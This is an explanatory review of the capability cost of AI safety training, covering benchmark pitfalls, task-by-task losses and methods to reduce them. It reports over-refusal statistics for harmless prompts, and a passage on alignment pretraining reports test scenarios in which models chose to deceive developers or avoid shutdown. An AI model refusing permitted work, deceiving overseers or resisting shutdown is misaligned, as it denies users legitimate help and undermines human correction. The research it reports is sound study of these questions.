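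With non-inferiority tests, the danger is a false pass. If a developer claims that the loss is within the margin on every benchmark, the model has to pass every test, and no correction for multiple tests is needed. This standard is hard to meet, because with ten independent benchmarks and an 80% chance of passing each, the chance of passing all ten is about 11%. If the developer instead runs ten tests and advertises the ones that passed, some passes may be luck, and a correction is needed.

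Another option is to combine the benchmarks into one test. Kübler and colleagues tried three ways of doing this:

- Pooling all the questions works best when the damage is spread across tasks, although large benchmarks then dominate the result.
- Looking only at the benchmark with the clearest drop works best when the damage is confined to one task.
- Fisher's method, which combines the p-values from the separate benchmarks, falls between the two.

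*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* found that losses can differ greatly between tasks, so a developer who only pools the questions from all tasks could miss the one skill that was ruined.

Publishing only some results can hide a loss even if every published number is correct. Suppose safety training lowers scores by exactly 1 point on each of 20 benchmarks, and each measurement has the standard error of 0.73 from the invented example. Some measured losses will be close to 2 points and some close to zero. If the developer publishes only the five smallest losses, their average will be about 0.1 points.

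It is hard to know how often this happens. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a company tries several models privately and submits the best. It calculates whether a published lead could be due to chance if the company had made a given number of hidden attempts, without claiming that any company did so. Readers could ask whether chance explains the results in a table with five benchmarks when twenty are in common use. Developers can avoid this suspicion by naming the benchmarks and the margin before they train the model, then publishing every result.

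### Tests that hide a loss

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models get nearly everything right, and Bean and colleagues note that standard benchmarks now saturate quickly. If most of the questions are far too easy for a model, safety training can weaken it considerably before it starts to get them wrong. Few answers will change, so the measured loss will be close to zero with a small standard error, and the model will easily pass a non-inferiority test.

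Very hard tests have the same defect. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 3.33% on SimpleQA before safety training, so with a 5-point margin it would have passed even if its score had dropped to zero.

A benchmark can have a reasonable average score and still contain many questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong. Kübler and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer each of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, ten times with a little randomness. It was right every time or wrong every time on 5,604 of them. They suggest removing such questions when the test is only meant to detect damage. This shortens the test without losing much information, but it also makes any drop look larger in points, so a margin set for the full benchmark no longer applies.

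Drug trials face a similar problem. A trial run too badly to tell a working drug from a useless one may find the useless drug non-inferior. A developer can guard against this by also testing a model known to be worse and checking that it fails. If it passes, the safer model's pass is very weak evidence that its capability held up. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* did something similar. With the same questions and the same 5-point margin, its test accepted one model as equivalent to GPT-5.2 and rejected GPT-4.1, which would have needed a 12-point margin to pass.

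Test questions can also leak into the training data, which researchers call *contamination*. Yu and colleagues warn that models trained on more and more of the internet may already have seen questions meant to be new to them, and Bean and colleagues note that reusing old exams and datasets raises the risk. Contamination could hide a small capability loss, because a model might still recite a memorised answer after safety training has damaged its ability to work the answer out. It could also lower the score without a real loss, if safety training disturbs the memorised answers but leaves the underlying skill intact. If the safety training data contains benchmark questions, the safer model will look more capable than it is.

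Neither review measures which effect is larger. A developer can check by writing new questions of the same kind and running both models on them, though Singh estimates it could take a thousand or more questions to confirm that a loss is under 2 points.

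## How much capability safety methods cost, task by task

Some of the largest recorded losses of capability occur in *reasoning models*, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers make them by training an ordinary chat model on worked solutions to hard problems, or by rewarding it for right answers. This greatly improves the model's maths and science but tends to undo some of its safety training. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, tried to restore the lost safety and measured how this affected the models' reasoning.

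### Two safety datasets and one reasoning model

They mainly studied s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that other researchers had built from a Qwen chat model. They trained one copy on each of two datasets of 1,000 harmful questions each. DirectRefusal, which they made, pairs every question with the same short piece of reasoning and a flat refusal. In SafeChain, which another team had made, a DeepSeek model reasons about each question at length before answering. Each copy went through its dataset five times, and training could change any of its parameters.

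Huang and colleagues measured safety by asking each model 1,000 new harmful questions and having a second model count the harmful answers. They tested reasoning with AIME 2024 (30 problems from a school maths contest), GPQA (198 graduate-level science questions) and MATH500 (500 contest problems). All figures are percentages.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
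| Original chat model | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it removed more reasoning ability than the reasoning training had added, leaving the model worse on all three tests than the chat model it was trained from. SafeChain reduced reasoning ability much less, but it left the model nearly twice as likely as the original chat model to give a harmful answer.

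Noise can't explain the DirectRefusal result, since the model got 214 fewer problems right on MATH500 alone. SafeChain's average loss of 7.1 points is less reliable, because it gives the 30 AIME problems as much weight as the 500 in MATH500, and the 10-point drop on AIME is only three problems. Across all 728 questions, the model's correct answers fell from 586 to 548, a loss of 5.2 points. That is about 2.4 standard errors even if we treat the two scores as independent, so the loss is probably real but somewhat smaller than 7.1 points.

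Huang and colleagues also tried both datasets on two other reasoning models of the same size, measuring capability only on GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered DeepSeek32B's score by only 1 point, or two questions, and cut its harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO32B lost 8 points with SafeChain, and its harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

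They conclude that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" when safety training follows reasoning training. The LIMO32B result isn't a trade-off, because the model lost reasoning ability without becoming safer. One of their sample conversations shows the same pattern. When asked for "the f word" in Spanish, s1.1-32B worked out the right vulgar verb before SafeChain training. Afterward, it still didn't refuse, but it could no longer find the word.

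### Whether later experiments repeat the result

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, found even larger losses in s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the first model. Its average on four reasoning tests fell from 57.8% to 18.5% with DirectRefusal. With two other safety datasets, it fell to 40.7% (STAR-1) and 21.1% (R1-ACT). This isn't a fully independent check of the first study, because Tiansheng Huang led that study and co-wrote this one, and the training recipe is nearly the same.

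Methods that make a model equally safe on some tests can reduce its capability by very different amounts. With either STAR-1 or R1-ACT, the model gave safe answers to 98.4% of the prompts in three tests of harmful requests. But its reasoning score fell by 17 points with STAR-1 and by 37 with R1-ACT. R1-ACT also did worse on a fourth safety test, with 40.0% harmful answers against 17.1% for STAR-1. A developer who had tried only R1-ACT would have greatly overestimated how much reasoning ability the model had to lose to become this safe.

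Some of these losses may come from missing or invalid answers rather than worse reasoning. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. After R1-ACT training, the model scored 4.3%, probably because it often failed to give a valid answer. Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments) for the reasoning and the answer together, and a model that is still reasoning when it reaches that limit gets no credit.

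A different group got much milder results. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, trained newer Qwen3 models of six sizes on their own versions of DirectRefusal and SafeChain. They averaged AIME 2024, GSM8K, MATH500 and GPQA, with eight answers to every question. The last two columns are in percentage points:

| Qwen3 model (parameters) | Average before | Change with DirectRefusal | Change with SafeChain |
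|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 44.95 | −4.33 | −5.09 |
| 1.7 billion | 64.87 | −0.89 | −3.94 |
| 4 billion | 74.47 | −0.18 | −0.54 |
| 8 billion | 76.08 | +1.90 | +2.60 |
| 14 billion | 82.56 | −0.79 | −3.50 |
| 32 billion | 82.69 | −0.32 | −2.87 |

At 32 billion parameters, training on DirectRefusal lowered the reasoning score by 31 points in the first study but only 0.3 points here. The ranking of the two datasets also reversed, as SafeChain now reduced reasoning more and left the model less safe than DirectRefusal did. On StrongReject, a test of harmful requests, the 32-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 5% of prompts before SafeChain training and 47% after it. Qwen3 models already refuse most of these prompts, so SafeChain may have replaced their existing safety training with something weaker.

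However, DirectRefusal made the largest model refuse 39% of a set of harmless prompts, up from 1.6%, a loss that a maths test can't measure.

The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters most. Lee and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Their models could write up to 32,768 tokens. They used 40,000 examples from SafeChain, including harmless requests, whereas Huang and colleagues used 1,000 harmful ones.

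LoRA can't be the whole explanation. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) also used it, and reports that SafeChain lowered the accuracy of four reasoning models by about 20%, even with extra reasoning examples mixed in. Lee and colleagues tested what appear to be two of the same models, both from DeepSeek, and found that SafeChain raised one model's average by 0.1 points and lowered the other's by 3.6. Any single figure for the capability lost to SafeChain therefore reflects one laboratory's set-up.

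The most promising explanation for the differences is how closely the safety examples resemble the model's own writing. Huang and colleagues suspected this when DeepSeek32B, which had learned from a DeepSeek model, lost so little capability after training on examples that a DeepSeek model had written. Lee and colleagues tested the idea by having a Qwen model and a DeepSeek model, both small and similar in size, write safety examples for each other. The Qwen model's reasoning average fell by 22.6 points after it trained on the DeepSeek model's examples. Xie and colleagues recovered much of the loss in s1.1-7B by having it rewrite the examples in its own words before training on them.

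The form of the training examples also affects capability. When Lee and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on its own refusals, it averaged 77.2% on reasoning. When they deleted the reasoning from those refusals but kept it in the answers to harmless prompts, the average was 57.8%. They suspect that making a model switch between thinking and not thinking disturbs its reasoning in general, but note that the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

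### Adding text about well-behaved AI

A developer can also try to influence a model's behaviour earlier, during pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some of them, about 1% of the training text was synthetic articles, stories and lecture transcripts in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and does the right thing.

The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding a shutdown. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model with the added text chose it 9% of the time. On scenarios that the synthetic documents hadn't covered, the rates were 40% and 6%.

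The cost depends on when the model gets the extra text. The researchers compared adding it throughout, adding it only in midtraining (a stage of higher-quality text at the end of pretraining) and adding it in a short final stage after that. These are the scores in percent after all the models had received the same post-training:

| Benchmark | Ordinary model | Added throughout | Added in midtraining | Added at the end |
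|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, academic subjects | 53 | 51 | 47 | 47 |
| ARC Easy, school science | 85 | 74 | 83 | 83 |
| GSM8K, school maths | 35 | 30 | 37 | 36 |
| PIQA, everyday physical reasoning | 66 | 55 | 58 | 63 |
| IFEval, following exact instructions | 62 | 62 | 62 | 61 |
| PopQA, factual recall | 11 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| CUTE, spelling and characters | 33 | 31 | 32 | 32 |
| Average | 49 | 45 | 47 | 47 |

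The paper calls this a minimal safety tax of at most 4 points, though the separate scores give about 4.6 points for the worst case. But when the model had the extra text throughout, it lost 11 points on both ARC Easy and PIQA. The PIQA loss is worse than it looks because each question has two options, so guessing gives 50%, and the model's lead over guessing fell from 16 points to 5.

The researchers also describe MMLU scores as largely consistent. That is fair for the model with the extra text throughout, which lost 2 points, but the other two each lost 6. A 6-point loss from 53% is 11% of the score, so it exceeds the "2–5% MMLU regression" limit whether that is measured in points or as a share of the score. Under that rule, the model that lost the most on average would pass and the other two would fail.

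Text about AI may not have caused all of this loss. The main source of pretraining text was a collection tuned for good results on MMLU, ARC Easy, GSM8K and PIQA, so almost any addition might lower those scores. Training a model with the same amount of synthetic text on another subject, such as gardening, would help separate the effect of text about AI from the effect of adding any text. Each training run took about 20,000 hours of processor time on high-end chips, so the researchers couldn't repeat runs to measure how much the scores vary by chance.

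### Losses behind a stable average

Even within mathematics, an average can combine a gain on easy problems with a loss on hard ones. When Lee and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on SafeChain, it gained 4.0 points on the school problems in GSM8K but lost 6.3 on the competition problems in AIME. It also lost 8.4 points on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The average loss was 2.9 points, but a company selling homework help would draw a different conclusion from these results than one selling research assistance.

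Most of the 8-billion-parameter model's apparent gain from SafeChain is doubtful. Its GPQA score rose by 7.5 points, while its AIME score fell by 4.2. But the GPQA score rose by 7 to 11 points under all six safety methods that Lee and colleagues tried, and it's hard to believe that six such different methods all teach graduate-level science. More likely, something about the answer format or the scoring had held the original model's score down, and any further training fixed it.

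Coding and languages other than English get much less attention. Huang and colleagues, Xie and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues all tested maths, science and general knowledge in English, and the seven benchmarks in the pretraining study don't include a coding test either. Older results on coding are mostly reassuring, since RLHF improved Anthropic's large code model in 2022. InstructGPT lost 3 to 5 points on translating French into English, even after OpenAI's remedy. But translating from French is a different task from reasoning or answering in it, so this result is weak evidence of what French users would notice.

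#### Calibration

A model can also keep its accuracy and lose its sense of when it is likely to be wrong. A model is well *calibrated* if it's right about 70% of the time when it gives its answers a probability of 70%. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, compared pretrained models with the finished versions that Google and Alibaba released. Their measure, *expected calibration error*, sorts the answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

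$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$, $n$ is the total, and $\text{acc}_m$ and $\text{conf}_m$ are the group's accuracy and average confidence. Zero is perfect. On MMLU-Pro they found:

| Model | Accuracy, pretrained (%) | Accuracy, finished (%) | Calibration error, pretrained | Calibration error, finished |
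|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.2 | 14.2 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9 | 29.8 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4 | 39.8 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4 | 47.8 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7 | 28.1 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1 | 32.8 | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6 | 43.1 | 0.06 | 0.45 |

Accuracy changed by at most 3 points and rose in three of the seven models, but calibration got much worse in all seven. Hu and colleagues attribute this pattern to overconfidence. If overconfidence accounts for nearly all of Gemma-3-27B's calibration error, the model's average confidence must be about 96% on a test where it gets 48% right. On GPQA, they found that average confidence rose from around 40% in pretrained models to over 90% in finished ones.

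This matters to anyone who uses a model's confidence to decide which answers a person should check. If the model's confidence is above 90% for nearly every answer, a rule such as "check whatever is below 80%" misses most of the mistakes. *SAVeR²* defines the safety tax as only the drop in reasoning performance, so this problem would not count toward it.

Safety training may not account for the whole loss of calibration, because a comparison with a pretrained model also includes the effects of the rest of post-training. A developer can repair part of the damage by rescaling the model's confidence afterwards, without retraining it, although this won't make its answers more accurate. Confidence here means the probability that the model assigns to an answer. When a chatbot writes "I'm fairly sure", that stated confidence may be better or worse calibrated than the probability.

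#### Variety

Hu and colleagues link overconfidence to the loss of variety that *The Alignment Tax* measured in Qwen3-14B, since a model that puts almost all its probability on one answer will keep giving that answer. They found the same loss of variety in Gemma-3-12B on NoveltyBench, which tests whether a model can give answers that are both varied and useful. The pretrained model's answers were more varied but less useful.

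A model that gives less varied answers can still be better at predicting how people's answers vary. Hu and colleagues also used SimBench, which tests how well a model predicts the spread of answers that a group of people would give. The pretrained model scored 7.7, while the finished model, whose own answers were more alike, scored 18.2. It makes sense for developers to test the particular kind of variety their product needs, such as different story ideas or a realistic range of survey responses.

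### Intended and collateral loss

Every lost point so far has been unwanted, but sometimes a developer wants the model to know less. If a model can no longer answer questions about making a virus more infectious, the drop in that score is the *intended loss*. If it also gets worse at ordinary microbiology, that is *collateral loss*, and only this second kind counts toward the alignment tax.

Training a model to refuse requests usually doesn't remove the knowledge it would need to answer them. Hu and colleagues found that scores on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of potentially dangerous knowledge, stayed about the same from the pretrained model to the finished one. To produce a model without that knowledge, a developer has to keep it out of the training text or remove it after training, which researchers call *unlearning*.

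O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, kept it out. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. The filter has two stages:

- The first looks for words from a list of biology terms, such as "pathogen". A document with fewer than two of them stays in, and more than 90% of documents pass this way.
- The second is a small language model that reads the flagged documents and decides which of them really contain the unwanted knowledge.

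The strictest version skips the second filtering stage and removes every flagged document. This removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the documents in a later training stage that used more specialised text. To keep the comparison fair, all models were trained on the same amount of text, which meant repeating some of the remaining text for the filtered models.

O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models knew much less of the target material, with "no observed degradation to unrelated capabilities". That finding doesn't cover closely related subjects, where collateral loss is most likely, and a general benchmark is a poor way to detect such a loss. About 450 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions are on biology, so if filtering lowered the biology scores by 10 points and changed nothing else, the overall score would fall by about 0.3 points.

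The filter's figures suggest that the risk is real. In the specialised stage, the word list alone removed 9.4% of documents, but adding the second check reduced this to 5.0%, so the check cleared nearly half of what the word list had flagged. In the strictest version, the model never saw any of that text, and some of it was presumably ordinary biology and medicine. O'Brien and colleagues chose to filter too much rather than too little, which is reasonable if missing a dangerous document is much worse than removing a harmless one.

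Even on the target test, a lower score can reflect both kinds of loss. The questions in its biology part, WMDP-Bio, are harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. One is about a difficulty in building a genetic system for large viruses such as SARS-CoV-2, and a vaccine researcher might well need the answer. The score also had limited room to fall, because O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model was at about 50% on this test when they stopped training it, and guessing gives 25%.

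Removing a dangerous capability justifies some unintended loss of other capabilities only if the removal lasts. Anyone can retrain a model whose parameters are public, and according to O'Brien and colleagues, several hundred training steps are usually enough to undo earlier safeguards. Their models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. However, the models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so filtering would protect a product with web search less than the test scores suggest.

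Unlearning methods are designed to control both losses directly. In *circuit breaking*, the developer supplies one set of texts to forget and another to retain. Training scrambles the model's internal activity on the first set and penalises any change on the second. It doesn't directly control the effect on material that resembles neither set, so a developer who wants to protect ordinary chemistry should include it in the second. O'Brien and colleagues left another method, TAR, out of their comparison, partly because in earlier tests it had made models less fluent and damaged skills it wasn't meant to affect.

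The 2026 pretraining study, which O'Brien co-authored, removed text about AI from one model's pretraining data. That text made up 9.3% of the data, a similar share to what the strict biology filter removed. The filtered model chose the misaligned action 31% of the time instead of 45%, and its average on the seven benchmarks fell from 49% to 48%. The largest drop was 5 points on CUTE, the spelling test, which is unrelated to AI, so the drop may be chance variation between training runs. Removing about a tenth of the text therefore need not do much general damage, but this experiment did not measure how a biology filter affects a model's knowledge of biology.

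### From small open models to frontier products

All these experiments used open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters. Researchers choose such models because they can train two copies differently and keep everything else the same, which outsiders can't do with a commercial product. This makes the experiments good evidence that a method can cause a loss of capability. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) caution in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, that strong evidence for an intervention's effect can still be weak evidence about other models.

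The Qwen3 results support that caution. The smallest model lost the most with both datasets, as the early Anthropic work would predict. But with SafeChain, the four models from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, in order of size, lost 0.5 points, gained 2.6, lost 3.5 and lost 2.9. Extending that series to a frontier model would be guesswork.

The first reasoning study probably overstates how much capability a commercial product would lose. Huang and colleagues call their pipeline simplified, and its safety stage contained only harmful questions, so it did not train the model to keep its maths ability. DeepSeek says the last stage of training for its R1 model worked on helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together. A company that notices a 30-point drop in maths before release will also fix it or discard the model.

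In other respects, the small experiments may miss losses. Lee and colleagues tested safety only on single requests, and the 6.9-billion-parameter models can't handle long documents or use tools. Customers now pay for models that work for hours on a codebase, where one unnecessary refusal or reasoning mistake can spoil the whole job. A 1-point loss on school maths problems doesn't show how often that would happen.

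A developer with a helpful-only version of its product could measure the loss directly by running both versions on the same ordinary benchmarks. If it makes the helpful-only version as Anthropic does, by training harmlessness away at the end, the extra training could lower that version's scores and hide part of the loss.

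## Reducing the loss before accepting it

A developer who has measured a loss should next ask whether another method would have made the model just as safe with a smaller loss. The model s1.1-7B lost about 20 points more in reasoning when trained on the safety dataset R1-ACT than when trained on another, STAR-1. A developer who knew about STAR-1 could not defend that extra loss as necessary for safety.

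The *Pareto frontier* is the set of options from which a developer can't raise safety without lowering capability. Any other option is wasteful, since some alternative improves safety or capability without reducing the other. Nobody knows where the frontier lies for a language model, so developers can only compare methods that somebody has tried.

### Averaging the models before and after training

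The simplest remedy needs no further training. A developer takes the model's parameters from before and after safety training and averages them:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-w)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + w\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

With $w = 0$ the average is the old model, and with $w = 1$ it is the new one. Lin and colleagues studied this method in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2024). According to Young's *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (2026), they measured how task performance changed as the alignment reward rose, and found that averaging gave the best trade-off. They also tried using a different $w$ for each layer of the network.

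*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* includes a newer test of plain averaging. The researchers trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 safety examples in two stages. The model first imitated safe answers and then went through *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They repeated this with several remedies, and higher is better in every column:

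| Version of the model | IFEval, exact instructions | MMLU, academic subjects | SimpleQA, short facts | AdvGLUE, robustness | StrongReject, safety | WildChat, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 67.28 | 71.07 | 1.90 | 46.30 | 56.59 | 15.80 |
| Safety training alone | 43.25 | 69.00 | 0.28 | 34.51 | 99.87 | 59.40 |
| With averaging | 62.11 | 70.21 | 1.04 | 43.67 | 83.29 | 36.00 |
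| With general data mixed in | 59.15 | 66.71 | 4.05 | 44.71 | 75.73 | 17.60 |
| With LoRA | 16.82 | 61.21 | 0.07 | 26.29 | 99.93 | 80.80 |
| With gradient projection | 57.67 | 70.00 | 3.28 | 43.73 | 94.48 | 45.80 |

Safety training alone lowered the IFEval score by 24 points. The averaged model had only 22% of that loss, and it kept 62% of the gain on StrongReject and 46% of the gain on WildChat. Across this model and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the largest drop that remained after averaging was 5.3 points, for the Qwen model on AdvGLUE.

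Averaging did better than mixing in general data on IFEval and StrongReject. But the model trained with general data did better on SimpleQA and AdvGLUE, so a developer who cared most about those two tests would still have reason to consider it. Here, LoRA did more damage than ordinary training on all four capability tests, despite its reputation for protecting a model's other abilities.

### Keeping safety updates away from general ability

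Averaging shrinks all the changes made by safety training, including the ones that made the model safer. Two newer methods are meant to remove only the changes that damage other abilities.

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, start from what a single layer of a model does, which is largely to multiply its input by a matrix of weights $W$. Let the columns of $K$ be the inputs that the layer receives while the model works on general tasks. If safety training changes the weights by $\Delta$, and $\Delta K = 0$, then

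$$(W + \Delta)K = WK + \Delta K = WK$$

and the layer's output on those tasks stays exactly the same. For example, suppose that a layer takes two numbers as input and the second is always zero when the model does maths. Training can then change the weights on the second number freely without affecting any maths answer.

The team built $K$ from 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, maths and coding, and worked out which directions those inputs hardly use. Their method, NSPO, keeps only the part of each reinforcement learning update that lies in these directions. They trained with about 11,000 safety prompts and used a separate model that detects harmful content to supply the reward.

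On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, NSPO cut the share of harmful answers from 41.9% to 19.5% on the SORRY-Bench safety test and from 13.8% to 0.5% on HarmBench. None of seven capability scores fell by more than 0.04 points. Llama3-8B-Instruct also became much safer, but some of its capability scores fell further.

Niu and colleagues write that most losses were within 1%, with a few exceptions of up to 2.67%. Young places these exceptions in maths and coding, but the largest drops there in the main results were 0.70 points in maths and 0.02 in coding. The largest drop overall was 2.92 points, when Llama3-8B-Instruct fell from 96.15% to 93.23% on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to everyday requests with another model's answers. The test has 805 prompts, so this drop is about 2.6 standard errors and probably a real loss. No drop in the main results equals 2.67, either in points or as a percentage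 of the starting score.

The trade-off also remains in the method's settings. General tasks use almost every direction at least slightly, so the researchers had to choose a threshold below which a direction counts as unused. A higher threshold made the model safer and less capable. When they increased the number of general examples from 500 to 2,000, fewer directions counted as unused, and the model became more capable and less safe.

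A second team had much less success with NSPO. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) ran it on four models and averaged the rate of harmful answers over seven tests. The rate fell from 2.87% to 1.18% on Qwen3-4B, but changed by no more than 0.1 points on the other three, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A safety method that barely changes a model will also preserve its capability. However, Li and colleagues were proposing a rival method and may not have tuned NSPO as carefully as its developers did, and the two teams used different graders for harmfulness. Someone with no stake in either method should repeat the comparison.

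#### Removing the conflicting part of a gradient

The projection method in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* works on gradients instead of inputs. A *gradient* gives the direction in which a change to the parameters alters some loss fastest, where a loss is a score that training tries to lower. The researchers compute a gradient for safety, $g$, and one for each general skill they want to protect. From the skill gradients they build a set of perpendicular unit vectors $u_1, u_2, \dots$ and subtract the overlap:

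$$\tilde{g} = g - \sum_j \langle g, u_j \rangle u_j$$

Suppose an invented model has two parameters, a safety gradient of (3, 4) and one protected direction, (1, 0). Removing the protected direction from the gradient leaves (0, 4). A small step along this projected gradient leaves the protected skill almost unchanged, but improves safety only 64% as much as a step along the full gradient (16 instead of 25 for the same learning rate).

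The method protects whatever the reference data represents. The researchers used one set of examples for helpfulness and one for truthfulness. After DPO, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 1.94% on SimpleQA with only the helpfulness set and 3.17% with only the truthfulness set, compared with 3.33% before training. The directions also go out of date as the model changes. When the researchers never recomputed them, the score was 1.50%, no better than without projection.

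In the two-stage Llama experiment, projection kept 88% of the StrongReject gain and left 40% of the IFEval loss, or 9.6 points, which was the method's largest remaining loss. Neither method was better overall, because averaging preserved more instruction following and projection preserved more safety. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after only the first training stage, projection beat averaging on both IFEval (63.0% against 61.7%) and StrongReject (87.4% against 66.7%). But it recovered almost none of the AdvGLUE loss, leaving the model 7.8 points below its starting score.

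Safety training also takes longer with these methods. In one comparison, it took 1 hour 49 minutes without projection, 2 hours 56 minutes with it, and 4 hours 5 minutes with general data mixed in. In Leike's terms, the developer accepts a higher development tax to avoid part of the performance tax, which is probably worthwhile for a model that many people will use.

### Changing only the words of a refusal

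SafeSteer, by Li and colleagues, is based on the idea that a refusal depends on a small vocabulary. They first make a "teacher" that refuses nearly everything by comparing a model's internal activity on 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions, then adding the difference to that activity while the model writes. When asked about cleaning a showerhead, one of these teachers warned that this was not recommended or safe.

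Next, they find the 50 tokens whose probability the teacher raises most consistently, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "harmful". The original model then writes answers to 100 harmful prompts, and training brings its probabilities closer to the teacher's on those 50 tokens alone. At each position in an answer, it minimises

$$\sum_{v \in S} p_s(v) \log \frac{p_s(v)}{p_t(v)}$$

where $S$ is the set of 50 tokens, $p_s(v)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to token $v$, and $p_t(v)$ is the teacher's. The usual version of this method sums over the whole vocabulary, which also pulls the words needed for maths or code towards a teacher that won't answer anything.

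At temperature zero, the average rate of harmful answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 4.59% to 1.48%, and its average score on five capability benchmarks rose slightly. Across four models, the largest drop on any single benchmark was 2.0 points, for Llama-3.2-3B on AlpacaEval. Llama-3-8B lost little capability, but its rate of harmful answers barely fell, from 3.75% to 3.54%.

At a temperature of 1, where the model's answers vary, the results are much worse for the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B. Its score on MATH500 fell from 35.4% to 23.8%, which is 58 fewer problems solved, and its score on the coding test HumanEval fell by nearly 7 points. Its rate of harmful answers fell only from 5.93% to 4.88%. The paper calls the degradation at this temperature negligible across the four models, which is clearly wrong for this one. Training can shift many probabilities without changing which token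 is most likely, so a test at temperature zero may miss the damage. This illustrates why Miller recommends testing a model at the setting its users will use.

Small design choices also matter. When Li and colleagues picked the 50 tokens from the original model's answers instead of the teacher's, they got mostly line breaks. After training on those tokens, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 75% of the prompts in JailbreakBench, up from 1%. The method also requires a model that can already refuse harmful requests, and the researchers tested it only on models with at most 8 billion parameters.

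### Training safety and reasoning together

A developer can also keep improving the threatened skill during safety training. *SAVeR²* does this for reasoning models with *verifiable rewards*, which depend on a checkable result, such as whether the final answer to a maths problem is right or whether a program works when it runs.

Safety has no equally firm check, so the researchers had GPT-4o grade each response to a harmful prompt on four points:

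- whether the model's reasoning assesses the danger of the request
- whether the reasoning and the answer are free of harmful content
- whether the two agree with each other
- whether the answer offers useful and safe advice as well as refusing

"Verifiable" has a looser meaning for safety than for maths. Splitting the reward into parts does seem to help. Without the reward for harmless content, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on one safety test fell from 98.4% to 66.4%.

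At each step the method compares the safety gradient with the reasoning gradient and, if they conflict, removes just enough of the safety gradient to end the conflict. If they agree, it leaves both unchanged. The projection method in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* removes the overlap in both cases, so it also discards changes that would have made the model both safer and more capable.

According to the paper's abstract, this effectively eliminates the safety tax, but the mathematics guarantees only that safety updates do no harm to reasoning *to first order*, meaning for very small steps. Real steps are larger, and the paper's bound on the remaining loss grows with the number of steps and the square of their size.

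The measured results are still good. The 7-billion-parameter model's average on the safety tests rose from 44.0% to 92.8%, while its average on five capability benchmarks fell only from 65.5% to 64.8%. The largest drop was on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, from 39.76% to 33.73%. Those scores are consistent with a test of 166 problems, which would make the drop ten problems, a little more than one standard error. The drop could be due to chance, but so could some of the gains, such as the 14-billion-parameter model's improvement on AIME, which was a single problem. The same model lost 3.1 points on MMLU, and a 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 lost 1.3.

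It's also unclear how much the gradient projection contributed. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model solved two fewer problems on LiveCodeBench, for a score of 32.5%, and scored 2.5 points lower on MATH500. Both differences are small enough to be noise.

The paper's definition of the safety tax counts only losses in reasoning, so it leaves out a larger loss, the increase in refusals of harmless prompts. On three sets of these prompts, the average refusal rate rose from 4.7% to 22.3% with special training to prevent such refusals, and to 47.7% without it.

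### A theory of the frontier

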